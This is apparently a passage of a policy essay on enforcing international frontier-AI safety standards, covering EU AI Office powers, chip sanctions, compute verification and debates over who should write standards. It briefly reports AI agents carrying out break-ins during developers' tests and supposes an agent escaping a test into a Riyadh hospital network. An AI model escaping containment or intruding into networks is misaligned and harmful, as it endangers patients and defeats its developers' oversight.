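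The AI equivalent of a banking licence would be a licence to release a model, which no US federal agency currently issues. The Basel Committee also has little power over a government that regulates its banks leniently. In 2014 it found the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", its second-lowest grade, and the EU faced no penalty. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators and, like the Basel Committee, relies on its members to act.

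#### Aviation safety

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well governments oversee their airlines and airports. National authorities, not ICAO, decide which aircraft may land. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses for itself whether other countries meet ICAO standards. When it downgraded Mexico in 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing US routes but not add new ones until Mexico regained its rating two years later.

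China applies the same standards, recognising foreign crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum. Governments that want to comply can also get help. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there.

For an AI developer, the equivalent of losing landing rights would be losing access to a country's customers. But while a ban on unsafe aircraft protects the people below them, someone abroad could still use a banned model to attack a hospital in the country that banned it. Governments also gain little from unsafe aircraft. Trager and colleagues point out that the great powers' interests largely coincide in aviation and in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but diverge more over AI.

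| Precedent | Sanction in its own field | Nearest substitute in AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATF | Banks avoid customers in listed countries | Chip and cloud companies do the same | Little effect on the United States, home of the main suppliers |
| Basel | A national regulator limits dividends or withdraws a licence | A national regulator limits or blocks a release | A government can go easy on its own developers |
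| Aviation | A country refuses landing rights or new routes | A country blocks a model's online service | It does not reach downloaded copies or attackers abroad |

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a Chinese-led paper with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Shanghai AI Laboratory and several foreign universities, calls for a system centred on the United Nations. It recommends learning from two other precedents, the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections and the World Trade Organization's binding dispute settlement.

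The International Atomic Energy Agency and the World Trade Organization (WTO) are both weak at enforcing rules against great powers. The atomic agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China have vetoes there. The WTO can authorise a country that wins a case to retaliate with tariffs, but its appeals body has not functioned since 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments. A losing government can therefore leave its case unresolved by appealing.

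### Access to the European market

The European Union already has a law that uses market access to control frontier developers, including companies based elsewhere that supply the EU market. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office since August 2, 2026.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how the office can increase pressure on a developer. It can demand documents, then test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to source code if necessary. It can require the developer to reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

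A fine's power to deter a company depends on how likely the company is to pay it. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion expects to earn an extra €200 million by releasing a model before finishing the required tests. The maximum fine is €600 million, so releasing early would lose money on average if the chance of that fine were above one in three. Losing all its European customers would cost the developer much more than the fine.

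When a developer under investigation offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the European Commission can make them legally binding. This provision would be especially useful for a common standard, because if an American or Chinese company promised to follow an international test method, the Commission could enforce that promise without a new treaty.

#### The first months of enforcement

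The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that they went to dozens of companies. In September, after AI agents had carried out break-ins over the summer, a Commission spokesman said publicly that the EU could recall models, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

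The office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about those break-ins, because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Legal experts dispute whether the AI Act covers such cases, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The law mainly concerns models that companies supply to the market, and these incidents began in the developers' own tests. By late November the Commission was asking for more details, including the number of incidents and where they had affected the EU. It is not known to have fined anyone or ordered a model off the market.

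This caution is partly deliberate. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical dialogue with companies as the preferred first step. But the office also has few staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. It and other groups have also urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check developers' claims about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies report about themselves.

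#### Who feels the pressure

The EU's AI Act has most force over American developers, because they earn a good deal of money in Europe. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon have signed the EU's code of practice, while Meta has refused. But American developers can turn to their own government for support. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he thought discriminated against American technology companies.

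The EU has more difficulty enforcing its rules against Chinese developers unless they sell services in Europe. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's service in January 2025, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone could still download the model's weights. The AI Act's strictest duties normally apply once training a model takes 10<sup>25</sup> operations, three times the estimate for DeepSeek-V3. The European Commission can extend those duties to a model trained with fewer operations if it is capable enough, but it would have to collect any fine from a company that might have no assets in Europe.

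Gulf developers have little business in Europe to lose. But if a data centre in Abu Dhabi serves an American model to a customer in Berlin, the EU AI Act's duties for model providers fall on the American developer. The EU can therefore influence what runs in a Gulf data centre without regulating the centre's owner.

EU rules are less certain to change models used outside Europe. Schwab and colleagues summarise the arguments on both sides. One is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere but provide full documentation only in Europe, because paperwork is cheap compared with training. The other is that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so making a separate European version would cost more than following the code worldwide. The second argument seems stronger for dangerous-capability tests, since a developer that tests a model for EU regulators also learns what the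 same model can do elsewhere. It is weaker for safeguards on a model's online service, which a company can switch on or off by country. A developer can also keep a model out of Europe, as Meta did with some versions of Llama in 2024.

### Chips as a sanction

Chip supply is a stronger lever over the Gulf states, whose data centres have accepted American conditions on security and customers to get chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains why a few countries could control the supply. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory those processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

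The United States is poorly placed to make China follow a common safety standard by withholding chips, because it already restricts chip exports to China for other reasons. A sanction encourages compliance only if complying would end it. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary for chip exports but probably not sufficient. China could accept every safety rule and still not get the chips, which leaves it little reason to accept the rules.

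Washington could promise specific chip exports in return for verified compliance. That would be a large concession, since chips sold for safe commercial models can also train military ones. The World Internet Conference argues that export controls have failed to stop AI from spreading and make countries less willing to cooperate on safety. The first claim is too strong, given how much trouble Chinese developers take to rent chips abroad, but the second is plausible.

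Nobody outside the United States could easily put pressure on American developers by restricting the chip supply. Taiwan depends on American military support, and the Netherlands has usually followed American policy on exports to China. China can restrict rare earths, which many electronics manufacturers need, but this would harm careful and careless developers alike.

### Weights that nobody can recall

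A regulator can order a company to take down a model's weights, and websites that host them may comply. But the EU's power to recall a model has little effect on copies that people have already downloaded.

Publishing a model's weights is a public act, so in the repeated game the probability of detection, p, is close to 1. The prospect of losing future cooperation could deter a developer that cares about it. But punishment cannot undo the release, and if the model gives real help with a biological weapon, the harm may continue long after the developer has paid its fine.

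A standard for open-weight models therefore has to apply mostly before the weights are published. Testers would need to examine a model with its safeguards removed, because some users will remove them. They would also need to fine-tune it (train it further on a small amount of data) to see whether dangerous abilities that seem absent can be brought out easily. A developer could then give access to vetted users first and publish the weights later, much as Z.ai briefly held back the weights of GLM-5.3.

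Even a perfect rule on publication would not cover theft. A government might keep a dangerous model closed, as agreed, and then lose its weights to a hacker who posts them anonymously. Its rival would not know whether the government had broken the agreement or failed to protect the weights. Common rules on securing weights would make disputes over such leaks rarer.

### What inspectors can find

Research on verifying AI agreements has focused on chips, because training a frontier model requires many of them and they use a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the task into finding hidden chips, tracking new ones and checking how known ones are used. They consider finding hidden chips the hardest.

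By one estimate, outsiders can find most data centres with at least 10,000 H100s or equivalent chips if nobody has tried to hide them. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs distinctive cooling equipment visible to satellites. In one experiment, software that analysed satellite images detected every data centre above 10 megawatts but none below. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hotel or hospital, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

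If a government tries to conceal a site, others cannot rule out a hidden site with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips. At the speed DeepSeek reported for training V3, 10,000 H100s would take almost a year to reach California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but 100,000 would take about five weeks.

Ownership records help limit how much could be hidden. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a company. Many of the rest are probably traceable too, but Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million could remain unaccounted for. Their estimate of what satellites can find is based on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

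*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests a check that would help with the chips already sold.

This 2026 paper proposes that a government pick chips at random and ask their owner to return them at short notice. An owner that had secretly passed the chips on could not return them. The paper also proposes video inspections of data centres, and describes export enforcement as a chance to test methods for later international agreements.

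#### Checking known data centres

Inspectors can visit a declared site and count its chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as feasible now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Counting the chips also does not reveal what they are computing.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to check an operator's declared work without chips that both sides trust. A device would record a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, of all data entering or leaving the data centre. If inspectors had doubts, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched the recorded traffic. The inspectors would not have to read all the data, but both sides would need confidence that no cable bypassed the device.

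If rivals do not trust such monitoring, they can demand much more access or ask each other to switch the chips off. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats switching off as a last resort, because the owner would also lose the income from running existing models. Switching chips off would suit an emergency pause better than a routine testing standard.

#### Checking the tests themselves

Chip monitoring is better for verifying a limit on training than for verifying a duty to test. Satellite images can show where a data centre is, but not whether the developer skipped a biological weapons test or gave the testers a weaker version of the model. Evidence of that would have to come from records, auditors and employees.

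Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, catalogues 28 ways to get such evidence and other signs of forbidden work. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have drafted a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, so the paper concerns stricter rules than a testing standard. Several of its methods would still be useful here:

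- Auditors could work permanently inside a developer, as US nuclear inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.
- Whistleblowers could get a share of any fine. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid out more than $2 billion in this way since 2010.
- Inspectors could visit a suspected site at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members this right with no possibility of refusal, but none has ever used it.

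Research on better algorithms is almost impossible to police through chips. Scher cites an analysis which found that about half of the advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing capacity than eight H100s. This is a serious problem for a ban on research. It also weakens a testing standard in the long run, because better algorithms make any training threshold less useful.

| Breach | Most useful evidence | What could defeat it |
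|---|---|---|
| A large undeclared data centre | Satellite images, power use, chip sales | Deliberate concealment |
| A small undeclared cluster | Whistleblowers, chip records | It looks like an ordinary building |
| Undeclared training at a known site | Inspections, traffic fingerprints | A hidden connection or untrusted equipment |
| A skipped or rigged model test | Resident auditors, records, employees | Loyal staff and a substitute model |
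| Publication of untested weights | The public files | Nothing, but it is too late to recall them |

None of these methods has to be perfect. If three independent checks each had a 10% chance of catching a breach in a given round, together they would have a 27% chance, just above the 25% needed in the original game. But the checks would have to fail for different reasons. Three inspectors who all relied on the developer's own records would catch little more than one would.

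### How to respond to a suspected breach

Koopmanschap and Barten discuss how to detect cheating but not how to respond to it. Ending cooperation for good, as in the repeated game, would be reckless because a bad test setting can look like cheating. A government could first ask for an explanation, then for a repeat test with observers. If these did not resolve the dispute, it could stop recognising the other country's test certificates for a fixed period, and leave the agreement only after repeated violations.

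A milder penalty requires better detection. Suppose a proven breach suspends cooperation for three rounds instead of ending it. With d at 0.8, the loss is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51, or about 1.95, compared with 4 if cooperation never resumed. The detection rate must then be at least 51%, up from 25%. Governments that want room to forgive an honest mistake would have to let inspectors see more.

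## Should standards start with allies, with Washington and Beijing, or with everyone?

Inspections and penalties apply only to countries that have accepted them, so much of the debate is about who should accept a standard first. Different groups could probably start with different parts of the work. Allied testing institutes can write test methods fastest, and Washington and Beijing have to agree on how to warn each other of incidents. An open body such as SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee on AI, is best suited to turning a finished text into an international standard. Many people would rather give nearly all of the work to one group.

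### Three models from 2024

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* compares three groups that could write frontier standards. The first is the signatories of the Seoul Declaration, a 2024 statement on AI by the European Union and ten US-aligned countries. The second is the United States and China, with or without the other signatories. The third is everyone, which the paper defines as the members of SC 42. The paper rates each group's legitimacy, expertise and responsiveness, which is how quickly it can write and revise a standard.

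| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Standards that suit it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Management, testing and measurement | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| United States and China | Medium | Medium | High | Management | Incident response and recovery plans |
| Everyone | Low | High | Low | Terminology, interfaces between systems | Shared methods for interpretability |

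These ratings are judgments. The last example is odd, because NIST does not consider methods for interpreting a model's inner workings ready for standardisation. A shared vocabulary would be a better example.

Events since 2024 have weakened the case for the Seoul group. The paper assumed that the group's members had similar values and would accept similar risks. By 2026 the European Union was enforcing binding rules on frontier models, while Washington had said it would not require licences. Washington also barred even its allies' citizens from Anthropic's newest models for more than two weeks that June. The institutes can still work well together, as the British and American ones did when they tested China's Kimi K3.

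The paper's view of the United States and China has held up better. It described incident plans as a good subject for the two countries, and in September 2026 their governments announced a channel for incidents. It also noted that China had no formal AI safety institute. CnAISDA, the network of Chinese institutions launched in 2025, partly fills that gap.

SC 42 had 39 participating members and 31 published standards in August 2024. It has grown since, but it normally revises a standard only every five years. People who want to include everyone now usually have the United Nations in mind instead, where governments negotiate directly and political disputes are harder to keep out.

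The UN scientific panel's figures for 2025 give a rough idea of what each group would cover. All countries except China together had 85% of the computing power in the largest known clusters and produced 67% of the year's notable models. The United States and China alone had 90% of that computing power and produced 88% of the models. An allied standard could therefore cover most of the hardware but would miss a third of the models, including Chinese ones that anyone in an allied country can download.

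### The case for allies first

Anthropic's Dario Amodei set out the most detailed plan in June 2026. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes a coalition of democracies that would coordinate their safety rules, defend one another against AI attacks and reject AI-powered repression. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely but deny them to adversaries, including China. The argument for starting with allies runs as follows:

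1. A few governments that trust each other can agree on a standard, share sensitive tests and revise both quickly.
2. The United States and its allies have most of the world's AI computing power and control the supply of advanced chips.
3. Other countries want those chips and the models that run on them, and will accept the standard to get them.
4. Allies should therefore write the standard first and admit others as they meet it.

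Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also wants the United States to lead. Anthropic argues that democracies must stay ahead in AI, partly so that they can shape the rules that govern it.

The claims about speed and chips are largely right. The claim that others will join is plausible for the Gulf states but doubtful for China. Amodei would admit less closely aligned countries that meet the coalition's standards. Those standards cover how a government treats its citizens as well as how developers test models, so passing every safety test would not be enough for China to join.

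An allied standard could also push China towards a rival one. When Amodei wrote in September that his proposed measures could "widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years, the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* reacted angrily. In its article *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the technology commentator Xiang Ligang called the proposals hostile, and contradictory because Amodei also says that slowing AI worldwide requires China's cooperation. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser's letter in *The Straits Times*, cites a study in which negative descriptions of adversaries made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats. The writer acknowledges that the study did not look at political leaders.

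Washington has sharpened the division. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*, describes a leaked State Department draft letter to 35 friendly governments. The draft says they cannot belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives, because "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". Kazakhstan, then the only country in both Pax Silica and the Chinese-led WAICO, would have to choose.

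Supporters can reply that China was building its own organisation anyway, since it proposed WAICO nearly a year before Amodei described his coalition. Allies can also publish a test method and submit it to SC 42, as the 2024 paper suggests, so that Chinese engineers can amend it. This reply works well for test methods, but much less well for a package that ties them to a policy of keeping China behind.

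Amodei no longer wants to leave the whole process to allies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he lists coordination among democracies before coordination with authoritarian governments, but adds that the steps need not come in strict order. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he praised the new US-China incident channel and called for more coordination with China on safety, while keeping the export controls.

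### The case for Washington and Beijing first

1. American and Chinese developers build nearly all frontier models.
2. A standard that binds only one country's developers leaves dangerous models available from the other, and puts the careful developers at a disadvantage.
3. Official texts in both countries name cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control as serious risks.
4. The two governments should therefore agree on rules for these risks before they try to bring in everyone else.

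IFP, an American think tank on innovation policy, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify compliance. IFP is responding to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked Washington to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

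The terms of such a deal may be harder to settle than its membership. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not accept an agreement on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. This is a strong argument about a slowdown, which could preserve the American lead. It matters less for a testing standard, because a Chinese developer that has to test whether its models help people make nerve agents can still overtake OpenAI.

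A pact between Washington and Beijing would leave out nearly everyone else it affects. According to the 2024 paper, such talks would probably take place behind closed doors, mostly without companies, civil society or developing countries. The agreement would also depend on the two countries' leaders, and the Geneva talks did not continue after a change of president.

Nuclear diplomacy offers a partial answer to the complaint about exclusion. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, negotiated changes with other governments, and opened the treaty for signature in 1968. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons were promised access to peaceful nuclear technology and talks on disarmament. Developing countries would probably ask for something similar in AI, such as access to models or computing power, before accepting a text drafted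 by Washington and Beijing.

Washington and Beijing can make an agreement less dependent on their two leaders by writing it into domestic law and naming the agencies that carry it out. Neither government has done so for frontier testing, and a US president could still order officials to stop talking to their Chinese counterparts. Drafting between the two governments is therefore safer if other countries can soon adopt the text, because it would then remain in use if the talks ended.

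### The case for everyone

1. A frontier model can harm people in any country, whether or not that country builds or buys such models.
2. Governments are more likely to follow and enforce rules that they helped to write.
3. Only a process open to all countries gives each of them that opportunity.
4. The United Nations, or another body that any country can join, should therefore lead.

China, Secretary-General António Guterres and many developing countries support this position. The Chinese-led report by the World Internet Conference adds that differences in wealth, capacity and priorities already obstruct cooperation, and that the rules must therefore also address unequal access to AI.

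*The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026), published by the Toda Peace Institute, a research organisation, offers a version less tied to Beijing. It argues that inspectors need access wherever the risks are, including in countries that the allies do not trust. Poor countries with weak hospitals and cyber defences are among the most exposed, yet they appear in Amodei's plan mainly as recipients of benefits. Ryan wants the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks to help set testing and reporting standards. He would start with a UN General Assembly process on how to verify frontier AI rules, and would eventually let a widely accepted body certify or restrict the most dangerous systems.

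Such negotiations tend to be slow and may produce very little. Ryan's own example is the Biological Weapons Convention. Countries spent a decade on a system for verifying it, and the effort collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. He argues that if verification is hard, governments should start working on it early. That is a sensible reason to open UN talks now, but it does not help a regulator decide what to do about next year's models. The 2001 effort also collapsed because one powerful country objected and the others could not make it stay, which had little to do with which countries were included.

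Open technical committees have a more limited version of the same problem. Drawing on interviews, *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* argues that traditional standards bodies should handle well-established "trailing-edge" issues and develop partners that can deal with the newest technical ones. On that view, SC 42 would be well suited to finishing a frontier standard but not to starting one.

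### Where the Gulf states would fit

| Who starts | Position of the Gulf states | Main gain | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allies | Junior members and hosts | Secure access to American chips and models | Freedom to work with China, and perhaps some control over domestic surveillance |
| Washington and Beijing | Outsiders in the talks, hosts afterwards | Less pressure to choose a side | Influence that comes from US-China competition |
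| Everyone | Full members | A vote on the rules | Little, unless the rules let inspectors into their data centres |

None of the Gulf monarchies is a democracy, so Amodei's coalition would have to admit them later or overlook some of its principles. He wants members to reject AI-powered repression and to have safeguards against surveillance and the abuse of autonomous weapons. A Gulf government might find those conditions harder to accept than any test of a model. Washington is less strict in practice. The UAE and Qatar are in Pax Silica, and Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) reported in November that both countries and Israel were deepening their cooperation with the United States.

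The Gulf states could also join the allied testing network at a lower rank. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* proposes three levels of membership. Core members with established institutes would make decisions, associates with newer programmes would contribute through working groups, and observers could take part in particular projects. As an associate, the UAE could help write rules for data centres without having a vote on dangerous-capability tests. This would suit the UAE, which wants to build AI infrastructure rather than compete on the most advanced models, according to i24NEWS's *UAE bets on US AI as Gulf emerges as battleground* (2026).

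Gulf states would have much to lose if Washington demanded complete loyalty. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) describes Chinese data centres, telecoms equipment and smart-city systems across Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar and Bahrain. It adds that cheap Chinese open models offer Gulf countries AI without the political conditions attached to American chips. The State Department's draft letter is about membership of Chinese initiatives and does not ban these products, but a Gulf government might reasonably wonder what Washington would ask for next.

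If Washington and Beijing agreed on a test first, an operator in Abu Dhabi could accept one set of results for American and Chinese models. But the Gulf states would have no say in the test, and they would have less to bargain with if the two powers stopped competing for their loyalty. They would have votes in an open process, and Saudi Arabia already takes part in SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI. Those votes would not get them chips, which may be why Gulf governments have put more effort into relations with Washington than into the standards bodies in Geneva.

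### A narrow common core

One compromise is to agree worldwide on a few matters and leave the rest to national or regional rules. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), argues for one version of this. It finds the same four risks in documents from several countries: cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. It proposes testing models before release if they were trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations and also go well beyond earlier capabilities. It also proposes reporting serious incidents within about 72 hours.

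The agreement it describes is mostly nominal. Its examples include the US executive order, the Shanghai framework and G42's policy, none of which legally requires any developer to test a model. Three changes would make the proposal more workable.

Manipulation should stay outside the core because a Chinese regulator might count political dissent as manipulation, while an American court might treat the same material as protected speech. California's list of catastrophic risks does not include manipulation.

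High capability alone should be enough to bring a model under the rules. DeepSeek-V3 fell far short of the lower computing threshold, so a rule that required both high computation and high capability could miss a dangerous model that someone had trained efficiently.

Incident reporting needs two deadlines. Seventy-two hours is reasonable for a report to a regulator, but it is too long if an AI agent is still inside a foreign power network. A first alert should go out within a few hours, even if it contains only the target, the model and a contact phone number.

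| Subject | Common core | National or regional rules |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | What counts, who receives the alert and how fast | Full reports, investigations and fines |
| Biological misuse | Which abilities to test, and the form of the report | Test questions, risk thresholds and safeguards |
| Cyber misuse | Public tests on flaws that software makers have fixed, and the form of the report | Classified tests and access for vetted users |
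| Political content, privacy and copyright | Nothing | Everything |

Thresholds are in the right-hand column because countries accept different amounts of risk. The Seoul signatories could still adopt common thresholds among themselves, as the 2024 paper recommends.

Suppose an American developer's AI agent escapes during a test and enters a hospital network in Riyadh. The US-China channel would not help, because neither the developer nor the victim is Chinese. Under a common core, the developer would alert a US contact office, which would warn its Saudi counterpart the same day. California would receive its own report later, and Saudi law would apply to any stolen patient data. Washington and Beijing can design the alert between themselves, but they should let other countries use it early.

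A weak global text could become an excuse for doing no more. World Trade Organization rules require members to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, so a developer might persuade its government to challenge stricter European tests as a trade barrier. The EU could answer that the global text did not provide enough safety, but it would win that argument more easily if its drafters stated in the text that it set only a minimum.

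The core also only partly covers loss of control. Governments lack a good common test for it, but they could include it in the definition of an incident, as the article suggests, so that a developer would have to report a model that evaded its safeguards. The core would leave out automated AI research. Amodei would test for it alongside the other dangers, and IFP wants the US-China dialogue to produce guidelines on it. But adding it now could delay agreement on everything else, since Washington and Beijing are competing over the speed of AI research.
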